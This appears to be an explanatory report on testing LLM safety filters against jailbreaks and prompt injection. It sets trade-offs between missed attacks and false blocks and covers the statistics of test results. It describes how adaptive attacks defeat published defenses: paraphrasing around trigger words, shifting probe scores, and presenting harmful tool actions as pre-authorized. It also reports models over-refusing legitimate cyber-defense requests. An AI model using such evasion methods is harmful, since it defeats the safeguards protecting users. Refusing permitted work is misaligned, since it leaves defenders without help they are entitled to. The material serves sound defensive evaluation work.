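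Maiorano began with a fixed set of 17 attacks. They produced 12 jailbreak findings and 3 leaks of the system prompt against the unprotected program, and the filter alone eliminated all 15. Ten repetitions gave identical results. Maiorano then took a broader set of 60 attack templates and told a model to write five paraphrases of each, keeping the intent but avoiding the original's trigger words.

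| | Findings removed, fixed set | Originals blocked, broader set | Paraphrases blocked, broader set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 of 12 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System-prompt leaks | 3 of 3 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

Most of the loss occurred before any jailbreaks were reworded. The filter that had looked complete on the fixed set blocked only a fifth of the jailbreaks in the broader set. The fixed set relied on famous phrases, and the filter's patterns matched many of them.

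The further fall under paraphrasing is less certain. The counts are small, five paraphrases of one template are not independent attacks, and Maiorano checked whether only 15 of the 300 paraphrases were still attacks. Telling the paraphraser to avoid trigger words is also almost certain to cause problems for a filter that looks for them, though a real attacker would try the same thing.

Maiorano also concludes that usage limits resist paraphrasing, because their block rate did not fall. But they blocked none of these attacks in the original wording, so the rate could not fall. In an earlier run, the tester sent requests so quickly that the rate limit cut them off, so the programs with that limit seemed to block 98% to 100% of attacks. Anyone testing a filter should make sure that no other control is blocking the attacks.

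### Learning a technique from one example

A trained filter might learn the technique behind an attack instead of its phrases. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied whether a developer who has seen one successful attack can quickly block others like it. They ran six published attack techniques against three models, each behind an input filter from Meta's Llama Guard family. For each technique, they gave the defense a few successful examples, sometimes only one. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers compared five ways of using this material.

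Retraining the filter worked best. With one example per technique, it cut attack success by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered variants, such as those that put the request in a different code. Text patterns written by a model cut the success of new attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than retraining did. A held-out test alone would have made the patterns look like a good alternative that needed fewer resources.

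Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, so nobody searched for a way past the retrained filter. Their method also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack. The measured harm to ordinary users was small, but the harmless conversations used for retraining and testing came from the same public collection, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped the result. This is the same kind of leakage as before, this time in the harmless conversations.

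Later systems update their filters continuously. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. It reached its best block rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. In *DARWIN* (2026), an automated attacker and a filter develop together. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes Sangfor's production filter, which went through six rounds of updates based on threats in live traffic. *GuardrailAgent* searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers on a schedule the user sets, such as weekly.

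Filters like these are harder to test because every update makes earlier results out of date. A filter that collects public attack data will eventually collect the public test sets too, and its scores on them will rise even if it is no better at stopping new attacks. The developer should record the date of every update and test with attacks collected afterwards.

### From one message to several

The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues covers six published defenses that alter or check a model's input. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down the assumption behind each defense and predicted how that defense would fail if the assumption was wrong. Several of the defenses, for example, rely on an attack containing a strange string of characters that they can disrupt or detect. In the audit's attacks, the harmful intent lay in the meaning of the whole text.

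The audit's results for each model also show how poorly one form of attack predicts another.

| Model | Single-message attacks that succeeded, no defense | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded, with monitor | Multi-turn conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
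| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 tied for best on single-message attacks but was worst on multi-turn attacks. The two columns use different attacks, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of adding turns. Still, a developer choosing a model from the single-message results would have had no warning of DeepSeek-R1's poor multi-turn result.

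The monitor for multi-turn conversations missed 2,220 of the 2,526 successful attacks (87.9%) and raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474 conversations. Pratap and colleagues count those 523 as false alarms, but the conversations appear to have been failed attacks, in which case an alarm was reasonable. They never ran the multi-turn attacks without the monitor, so the number it prevented is unknown. They also had to supply their own rule for when to stop a conversation because the published design did not specify one, so they tested only one version of the monitor.

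Some defenses seemed to make models less safe. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and single-message defense, more attacks succeeded than with no defense. The largest increase was on Phi-4, where attack success rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, a defense that scrambles a few characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the scrambling left the meaning intact but disturbed the surface text that the model had learned to refuse.

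That explanation is plausible but unproven. Attack success on Phi-4 fell by 13 points even with the filter that flagged nothing, so a 14-point change could be mostly variation between runs. Two of the 11 increases also occurred with that filter. There is stronger evidence that a defense's effect depends on the model. With a defense that masks parts of the prompt and has the model fill them in, attack success fell from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. Developers should test a defense on the model they will use and compare the results with those for no defense. Pratap and colleagues also recommend this, and they recommend including at least one family of multi-turn attacks in the tests.

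All of these attacks came from a fixed collection, and nobody changed them to beat a particular defense.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues developed attacks against 12 published defenses. For most of these defenses, the original papers had reported attack success near zero. The attacks all repeated the same loop of proposing text, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts. In some experiments, a program revised the attempts by using the model's gradients or by training an attacker model. In others, a language model revised them, and in a public competition, people revised them.

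The researchers compared a fixed attack with the rewriting search against seven of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. These results are for agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median number of queries includes only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Legitimate tasks completed |
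|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
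| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the search still found attacks that got past them in most scenarios. PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 74% without a defense.

The other five defenses did no better. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, up from a reported 2%. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimized system prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, another training method. StruQ, also a training method, failed in every case tested, as did Data Sentinel, which hides a secret test in the prompt and was reported to miss almost no attacks.

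More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could work on a scenario and the search ran once. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75%.

The competition also offers some evidence in the defenses' favor. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. That is a large reduction for an attacker with one or two tries, even though the competitors as a group beat the defense. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken at all, not how much work it took, and they gave their automated attacker a lot of help. When it attacked filters, it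 saw the confidence score as well as the decision, which many real users would not see. The researchers accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers.

An attack search can also find inputs that the judge scores highly even though they don't defeat the defense. One of the automated attackers earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which achieved nothing useful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand, and a developer running a similar search needs to do the same.

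A defense that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a search that assembled prompts from stock sentences succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model, but only 3% of the time when a guard model screened it. An attacker model that rewrote its own prompts got past the guard 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search's budget. The study also tested a filter that read the model's internal signals. It was good at separating ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the adapted attacks because the search had moved their scores into the harmless range.

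### Defenses that control actions

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the researchers' own attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) propose a test for the wider class of defenses that check or restrict an agent's actions from outside the model, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They argue that these defenses, like the ones already broken, have mostly been tested on fixed benchmarks.

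The protocol assumes an attacker who knows the policy and optimizes against it. The attacker may disguise where text came from, trick the user into approving an action, or look for indirect ways to leak information. The tester records attack success, the remaining usefulness, how often the system asks the user for approval, and the added running cost.

The researchers first ran the protocol on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates, so they targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorized. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and they repeated the test three times.

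| AgentDojo application | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. On average it did worse than the standard attack it was meant to improve on, possibly because its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers wrote one attack by hand and did not optimize it, although their protocol calls for optimization. The Workspace results don't help the comparison because the agent ignored the planted instructions there even without a defense. With Progent under the standard attack, the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

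Rewording an attack should be less likely to get it past a fixed rule about actions than past a classifier, and the action filter in Yin's experiment also withstood attacks rewritten after each refusal. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, describe their result as preliminary and consistent with that expectation. They have not run a stronger attack that tries to do harm using only the actions the rules allow.

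### Deciding how long to attack

Developers can reasonably object that adaptive testing takes a lot of resources and has no definite end. A replay of 1,000 attacks ends after 1,000 decisions, but an adaptive search that has found nothing might succeed on the next try. Nasr and colleagues agree that failing to break a defense this way cannot prove it robust.

A stated attack budget makes this testable. The developer fixes the budget in advance and reports it with the result. The budget specifies the number of harmful goals, the queries allowed for each, the number of fresh starts, the attacker model or the hours of human work, and what the attacker sees after each try. Readers can't interpret the claim "No adaptive attack succeeded" without these details.

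An attacker's success rate can rise sharply with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and a hundred would be about 38% and 99%. The reported rates rise more slowly, which suggests that some targets are much harder than others. If developers report success rates for several attempt counts, readers can use the one that fits their own threat model.

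The number of queries needed is often manageable. In the search by Nasr and colleagues, progress usually stopped after 100 to 200 queries, although the limit was 800. People beat scenarios that the search could not, so stopping at 200 queries can still miss weaknesses. The researchers expect several independent searches to do better than one long one. A service that suspends accounts after repeated blocks might justify a lower query limit, provided attackers can't simply open new accounts or practice on a copy of the filter.

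A search makes better use of its budget when it starts from attacks that already work. Peng and colleagues note that attackers can modify an existing jailbreak until it passes an updated defense. The developer can likewise start from archived attacks, so the search doesn't use its first queries to rediscover known techniques. The search will also tend to stay close to those techniques, which is a reason to reserve part of the budget for searches that start without any known attacks. When comparing two filters, the developer should give both searches the same starting attacks. If the pool contained only attacks that had beaten the incumbent, the search against the incumbent would start with a large advantage.

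For the invented service, the engineers might choose 50 harmful goals and allow 200 queries for each. Testing filter A and candidate B separately would take up to 20,000 queries, equal to 2% of the service's daily traffic, plus the cost of the attacker model and of people to check the successful attacks. The engineers could start half of the searches from archived attacks that had beaten either filter. Any new attack that works goes into the archive, and the replay test for the next candidate will include it. The engineers will also need to run a new search against that candidate, because the attacks found against A and B will by then be recorded attacks.

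## Utility gates: limiting what a filter costs its users

A filter that blocks every request would stop every attack in the invented service's archive, but nobody could use the service. A test that contains only attacks can't distinguish this filter from an excellent one. Before the engineers run candidate B on the benign requests, they should decide how many false blocks would be too many.

### A limit or a weighted score

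A utility gate treats lost usefulness as a constraint. The developer looks for the filter with the lowest miss rate among those that meet conditions such as these:

- The false-block rate is at or below a set limit.
- The whole system still completes a set share of legitimate tasks.
- The filter adds no more than a set delay.

A filter that fails any condition is out.

The alternative is to add everything up into one score. In a small project, Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, searched automatically for the best combination of system prompts and filter settings, using a score in which lower is better:

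score = 0.4 × malware attack success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmful answers to benign prompts + 0.1 × delay

The third term counts harmful answers, not refusals, so a filter that refused everything would score very well. Such a filter could still beat a useful one if the term counted false blocks instead. Suppose a filter lets 20% of each kind of attack succeed and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests. Leaving delay aside, it scores 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.162. A filter that refuses everything scores 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. Abdulkadir picked the weights by hand and expects a real deployment to use separate objectives or constraints.

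Choosing better weights for the errors helps. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the blocking threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. This makes sense when ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, and a filter that blocked everything would score very badly. But a filter can add any number of false blocks without worsening its score if it also misses enough fewer attacks, and the total doesn't show that trade-off.

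Hard limits can also produce awkward results. Under a limit of 0.4%, a filter with a false-block rate of 0.41% fails and one with 0.39% passes, even if the first misses half as many attacks. The owner can raise the limit, but then someone has to argue openly for blocking more customers.

### Moving the threshold

Many filters score each request and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more attacks and more legitimate requests. A developer can plot the rates of missed attacks and false blocks at every threshold as a curve, which shows every trade-off the filter offers. Under the gate, the developer then uses the lowest threshold that keeps the false-block rate within the limit.

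Researchers often summarize such a curve by its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate request. AUROC covers many thresholds that no owner would use. With a limit of 0.4%, only one end of the curve matters, and a filter with a higher AUROC can perform worse there.

The curve also depends on the attacks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3 at a single setting. The filter caught 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of legitimate requests. It caught only 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo, so its miss rate roughly tripled, while its false-block rate was nearly the same at 10%.

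A filter's threshold can become unsuitable even when the filter hasn't changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines filters that read a model's internal signals and keep their old threshold after the developer updates the model. The researchers count a filter as damaged if the update at least doubles its false-block rate or cuts it by at least half. A large drop matters because a filter that flags less may also be missing more attacks. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it can stay high while the false-block rate doubles. The developer therefore has to repeat the utility test after changing either the model or the filter.

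Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better filter or a second model to check its decisions. Kramár and colleagues combined a full language model with a probe, a small classifier that reads Gemini's internal signals and needs very little compute. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When it passed on about 8% of requests, the pair had a lower weighted error than either had alone, although those estimates were very uncertain.

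### Choosing the harmless requests

A false-block rate depends on the traffic, so a developer who wants to estimate how many customers a filter will turn away needs a random sample of production requests. As with the attack archive, the sample has to include requests that the incumbent filter blocked, because without them the incumbent's measured false-block rate would always be zero.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a similar effect in a study of image filters, whose researchers removed images that the filter flagged and rewrote prompts that set off false alarms. This selection produced their reported false-block rate of 0.0% to 0.4% on clean data. In the paper's own tests, one filter blocked 76% to 81% of harmless text chosen to be difficult. The ratio between the two results is meaningless because they involve different material, but a rate near zero on easy material is poor evidence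 that a filter rarely over-blocks.

Random traffic contains few borderline requests, so the developer also needs a set of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 such prompts. Kramár and colleagues use one set of ordinary material unrelated to cyberattacks, including user traffic with personal details removed, and separate sets of "hard negatives", which are harmless but close to the boundary. They also test random traffic with very long inputs, because some of their earlier designs raised too many false alarms on long texts. Each set needs its own limit on false alarms, because an average across sets would depend on the share of requests from each.

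Published benchmarks rarely match a particular service's traffic. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 filters on material from models that reason before they answer. One of the more balanced, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 9.11% of harmless ones. At that rate, the invented service would turn away about 91,000 legitimate requests a day. Its real traffic may be much easier to classify, but the benchmark can't show how much easier. *TRACE* also found that LlamaGuard-2 blocked harmless material far more often than it missed harmful material, whereas the LlamaGuard models in Young's tests let nearly everything through. Differences in model versions and prompts may both have contributed.

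Attackers can exploit false blocks too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* discusses an attack that makes imperceptible changes to ordinary images so that a filter flags them. These false blocks make the service worse for everyone, and users may eventually switch the filter off. Evaluators whose threat model includes this attacker need to test for false blocks on deliberately altered harmless inputs.

### When an average hides one group

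Specialists often have legitimate reasons to write things that look dangerous. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%.

| Task | Requests refused |
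|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses in a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

The models refused nearly half of the requests in one task and none in another, which the average does not show. Refusal rates also varied by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

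These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate filter, so the percentages don't predict what any filter will do. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by matching text patterns, and they counted vague or deflecting answers as refusals. Campbell's summary in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026) calls the 12.2% "outright" refusals, but the paper's definition is broader, so the share of plain refusals may be lower.

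Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Stating that the work was authorized seemed to increase refusals, from 11.6% without such a statement to 21.8% with one. Prompts with both were refused 50.0% of the time, but this is weak evidence because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them.

Campbell and colleagues also rewrote refused prompts to remove the claim of authorization, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, since some refused prompts might get an answer on a second try even if unchanged. A filter cannot check a claim that a user types into a prompt, and an attacker can type the same words. Campbell recommends that the system supply authorization as a separate signal. A company could, for example, attach it to a verified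 account.

Averaging across all users can let a harmful filter through a utility gate. Suppose security staff send 2% of a service's legitimate requests, and a filter wrongly blocks 10% of their requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall false-block rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. The filter would pass a gate that allows up to 0.4%, even though it blocks one in ten legitimate requests from security staff. To prevent this, the owner can set a separate limit for each important group and collect enough of that group's legitimate requests to check whether the filter meets it.

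### Uber's choice of model

Pal and colleagues at Uber faced the trade-off when they chose the language model for their filter. They compared five models on generic attacks and on three sets of legitimate requests to one of the company's agents: its most frequent requests, a random sample, and a larger collection.

| Model | Frequent requests approved | Random requests approved | Extensive set approved | Generic attacks approved | Median delay |
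|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 67% | 53% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 83% | 77% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 93% | 85% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99% | 96% | 96% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 15% | 95 ms |

The model Uber deployed let through more generic attacks than any of the others. Qwen2.5-3B was faster and missed fewer of these attacks, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, and it did worst on the requests customers make most often.

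Qwen3-VL-30B let through less than half as many generic attacks as the deployed model, and its approval rate for legitimate requests was only one to three percentage points lower. But it was too slow to qualify. Uber wants 90% of filter calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, and half of this model's calls took 150 milliseconds or longer. An owner who could tolerate a slower service might reasonably have chosen it.

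In Uber's later tests, a small gain in security came with a larger increase in false blocks. The engineers gave the filter a list of permitted purposes and then added a list of forbidden ones. The second list raised the share of bad messages that the filter caught from 95.3% to 98.0%, but it also raised the share of good messages that the filter blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. Bad messages made up nearly half of that benchmark. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic, so the filter would block far more good messages there for each additional bad one it caught.

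The definition of a legitimate request can matter more than the choice of filter. Uber's filter blocked 92.2% of test messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. The same filter decisions give a false-block rate of 3.6% if these mixed messages should be blocked, and 17.1% if they should be allowed because they contain something legitimate. The owner should decide how to treat such cases before setting a limit on false blocks.

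A false-block rate can also leave out requests that never reach the filter's model. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% in production, but the system also rejects 2.1% of prompts because they are too long to check. If most of these are legitimate and the customer gets no answer, the length limit blocks more legitimate requests than the filter's mistakes do. A utility gate should count both false blocks and length rejections.

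### Damage without a block

A defense can also ruin an answer without blocking anything, so the gate needs a limit on how far task success may fall. Hong and colleagues tested defenses on 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 open-ended tasks, all harmless. The defenses included the output word filter described earlier and an input filter that removes words such as "bomb" and "kill" from the request. The table gives results for the six commercially hosted models. All figures except attack success are percentage-point changes from the results with no defense.

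| Defense | Attack success, before and after | Multiple-choice accuracy | Following several instructions | Refusals on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output word filter | 26.5% to 2.7% | −60.6 | −71.5 | +29.5 |
| Back-translation (reconstructs the prompt) | 26.5% to 4.6% | −78.5 | −51.9 | +2.6 |
| Input word filter | 26.6% to 9.9% | −69.0 | −86.1 | +35.9 |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% to 22.8% | −2.8 | −5.9 | +0.4 |

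The word filters caused many refusals, which a false-block test would have detected. Back-translation hardly increased refusals on the open-ended tasks but destroyed the models' ability to do them. A developer who measured only false blocks would have thought it did almost no harm. The word filters are deliberately crude, so their losses don't indicate how much a trained classifier would reduce the models' usefulness.

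Multiple-choice questions can miss damage too. On the five open models, SmoothLLM raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered the models' success at following precise instructions by 13.9 points. It also took more than 100 seconds per run, too slow for most live services.

For agents, a small false-block rate can add up over a task. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.35% of legitimate steps. If the errors are independent and each task has 20 steps, the filter interrupts about 6.8% of legitimate tasks. The false-block limit for each step therefore has to be much stricter than the limit for the whole task.

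In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested utility before resistance to attacks. They grouped defenses by where they act and how many they combine, then measured how well the protected models answered ordinary instructions. They tested only the four best defenses in each group against attacks. This order saves a lot of work, because attack tests need many more queries, and it prevents a high block rate from being used to excuse a defense that makes the model useless.

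Their cut, though, ranks filters against each other instead of setting a fixed limit. A moderation filter that lowered answer quality by 16.6% was dropped because other filters in its group did better. A combination of three prompt changes that lowered quality by 17.6% was kept because it had weaker competition. A fixed limit would have held both to the same standard. Ranking is reasonable for a research comparison, but it could leave a service owner with the least bad of several unacceptable filters.

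Luo and Han's final tests also show why one measure of usefulness isn't enough. With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, their lightest recommended combination wrongly rejected 1.2% of XSTest prompts and lowered answer quality by 6.3%. Their most secure combination wrongly rejected more of those prompts, 7.6%, but raised answer quality by 1.4%.

### Limiting misses instead

Some owners set a fixed miss rate and reduce false alarms as far as they can. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a language model that screens alerts about passwords and keys left in program code. The original scanner raises many false alarms, which the model is meant to suppress. If it suppresses an alert about a real key, an attacker may find the key before the developer does.

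GitHub therefore set a floor on recall, the share of real credentials that the system still reports. Among the versions that stayed above the floor and met limits on delay and cost, it chose the one that removed the most false alarms. The article illustrates this with two invented experiments. The one that greatly improves precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is dropped because its recall falls below the floor, while the one that improves precision less proceeds because its recall stays above it.

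On its offline test data, GitHub cut false alarms by 95% and stayed within its recall limit. It did not publish the limit, so readers can't tell how many alerts about real credentials the system would suppress. GitHub also warns against labeling every dismissed alert a false alarm, because the developer may have replaced the key, accepted the risk or wanted to clear a blocked workflow. Safety filters have the same problem when developers treat a user's complaint, or the lack of one, as proof that a block was wrong or right.

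An owner can limit both misses and false blocks. If the invented service allowed at most 5% misses and 0.4% false blocks, filter A would fail because its miss rate is 6%. If no filter meets both limits, the developer has to improve one or the owner has to decide which limit to relax.

### Candidate B at the gate

The engineers now run candidate B on the 20,000 benign requests. It wrongly blocks 100 of them (0.5%), compared with 60 for filter A. At a million requests a day, B would block about 5,000 legitimate requests a day. B fails the 0.4% gate even though it catches more attacks than A.

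The engineers raise B's threshold and call the result B2. It misses 45 of the recorded attacks and wrongly blocks 70 benign requests.

| | Filter A | Candidate B | Candidate B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks missed, out of 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Benign requests blocked, out of 20,000 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| False-block rate | 0.30% | 0.50% | 0.35% |
| Legitimate requests blocked per day | about 3,000 | about 5,000 | about 3,500 |
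| Attacks blocked per day, at replay rates | 94 | 96 | 95.5 |
| Share of blocks that are attacks | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Within the 0.4% limit | Yes | No | Yes |

B2 passes on the measured rate, but the engineers still have to check whether 70 blocks in 20,000 requests is enough evidence to rule out a true rate above 0.4%. They also chose the threshold using the same requests, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by setting thresholds on one dataset and measuring errors on another.

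The second-to-last row of numbers may be surprising. On the two test sets, B2 blocks 955 attacks and 70 legitimate requests, so 93% of its blocks are correct. In production, under 3% would be. The filter hasn't changed, but attacks make up about 5% of the test requests and only 0.01% of real traffic. In general:

share of blocks that are attacks = attack share × (1 − miss rate) ÷ [attack share × (1 − miss rate) + legitimate share × false-block rate]

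For B2 this gives 0.0001 × 0.955 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.955 + 0.9999 × 0.0035), or about 2.7%. B2 blocks about 37 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. The service should therefore not suspend an account after a single block, and it should give blocked users a polite message and a way to appeal. The number of blocks per day is also almost useless for estimating how many attacks the service receives.

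### Who decides what a missed attack is worth

The 0.4% limit implies a judgment about how bad a missed attack is, which the owner can calculate. Replacing A with B2 would stop 1.5 more attacks a day and block 500 more legitimate requests, or about 333 for each extra attack stopped. Replacing B2 with B would stop another 0.5 attacks a day and block another 1,500 legitimate requests, or 3,000 for each extra attack stopped. An owner who accepts B2 but rejects B is treating one missed attack as equal in harm to somewhere between 333 and 3,000 false blocks.

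Stating the limit this way makes it easier to debate. If a typical missed attack produces a rude poem, frustrating 333 customers to stop one more isn't worthwhile, and the service should keep filter A. If it leads to a large theft, frustrating 3,000 might be acceptable. The answer also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks were ten times as frequent, B would make 300 false blocks for each extra attack it stopped, and the owner might want to relax the limit.

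The engineers who build the filter should set the limit together with a product manager and, where outsiders could get hurt, someone whose job is to represent them. The engineers see the attacks that get through, but customers who give up after a false block rarely report it. A product manager sees the lost customers but may give too little weight to harm to people who don't use the service. Pal and colleagues leave acceptable error rates to each application. GitHub advises teams to define success and the limits before they evaluate anything, which also stops them from adjusting the limits to suit a favorite candidate.

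A single limit on false blocks often doesn't suit all traffic, because some missed attacks do far more damage than others. Suppose 1,000 of the service's million daily requests concern dangerous diseases. Blocking 5% of the legitimate ones would add about 50 false blocks a day, raising the overall false-block rate by about 0.005 percentage points. The owner might accept that for much better protection against the worst attacks. But those 50 requests would come mostly from students, doctors and researchers, so the owner should test the filter separately on requests from these groups and give them a way to get verified access.

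## How much a test result proves

Candidate B2 missed 45 of 1,000 recorded attacks and wrongly blocked 70 of 20,000 benign requests. Other samples of the same size would have given somewhat different counts, so B2's true rates are probably not exactly 4.5% and 0.35%. The engineers need to know how far off these rates could be, and whether B2's lead over filter A could be due to chance.

### When a test finds no failures

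The simplest case is a filter that misses nothing. If its true miss rate is p, it stops any one attack with probability 1 − p. If the attacks are independent, the chance that it stops all n of them is

chance of no misses = (1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that misses 1% of attacks therefore has a 36.6% chance of a perfect score on 100 attacks.

A perfect score makes high miss rates implausible. The usual cut-off is the miss rate p at which a filter would have only a 5% chance of stopping all n independent attacks, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero misses in 1,000 independent attacks give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the miss rate.

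The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests. If the true miss rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on what the developer knew before the test, so it may not be 95%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to published safety tests. The paper counts harmful outputs from a model, but the calculation is the same for attacks that pass a filter. One public test set has 313 prompts. A system that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would have a 73.1% chance of showing no failures in a test of that size. A test would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

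| True failure rate | No failures in 250 tests | In 520 | In 2,100 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues that these tests have value, because a clean result can be strong evidence when failures would be common. If a developer is deciding whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one failure in 520 would shift them the same way, by a factor of about 7, because a system with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is very weak evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

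The shift the developer needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. Starting from even odds, a developer who thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the developer can run at most 100,000 tests and the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result can't double the odds. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

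### Twenty variants of one attack

All of these figures assume independent attacks, but attacks from one family tend to succeed or fail together. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of attacks in a family, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks from the same family. If ρ is 0, two attacks from the same family are no more likely to have the same outcome than two from different families. If ρ is 1, the filter stops either all or none of the attacks in each family.

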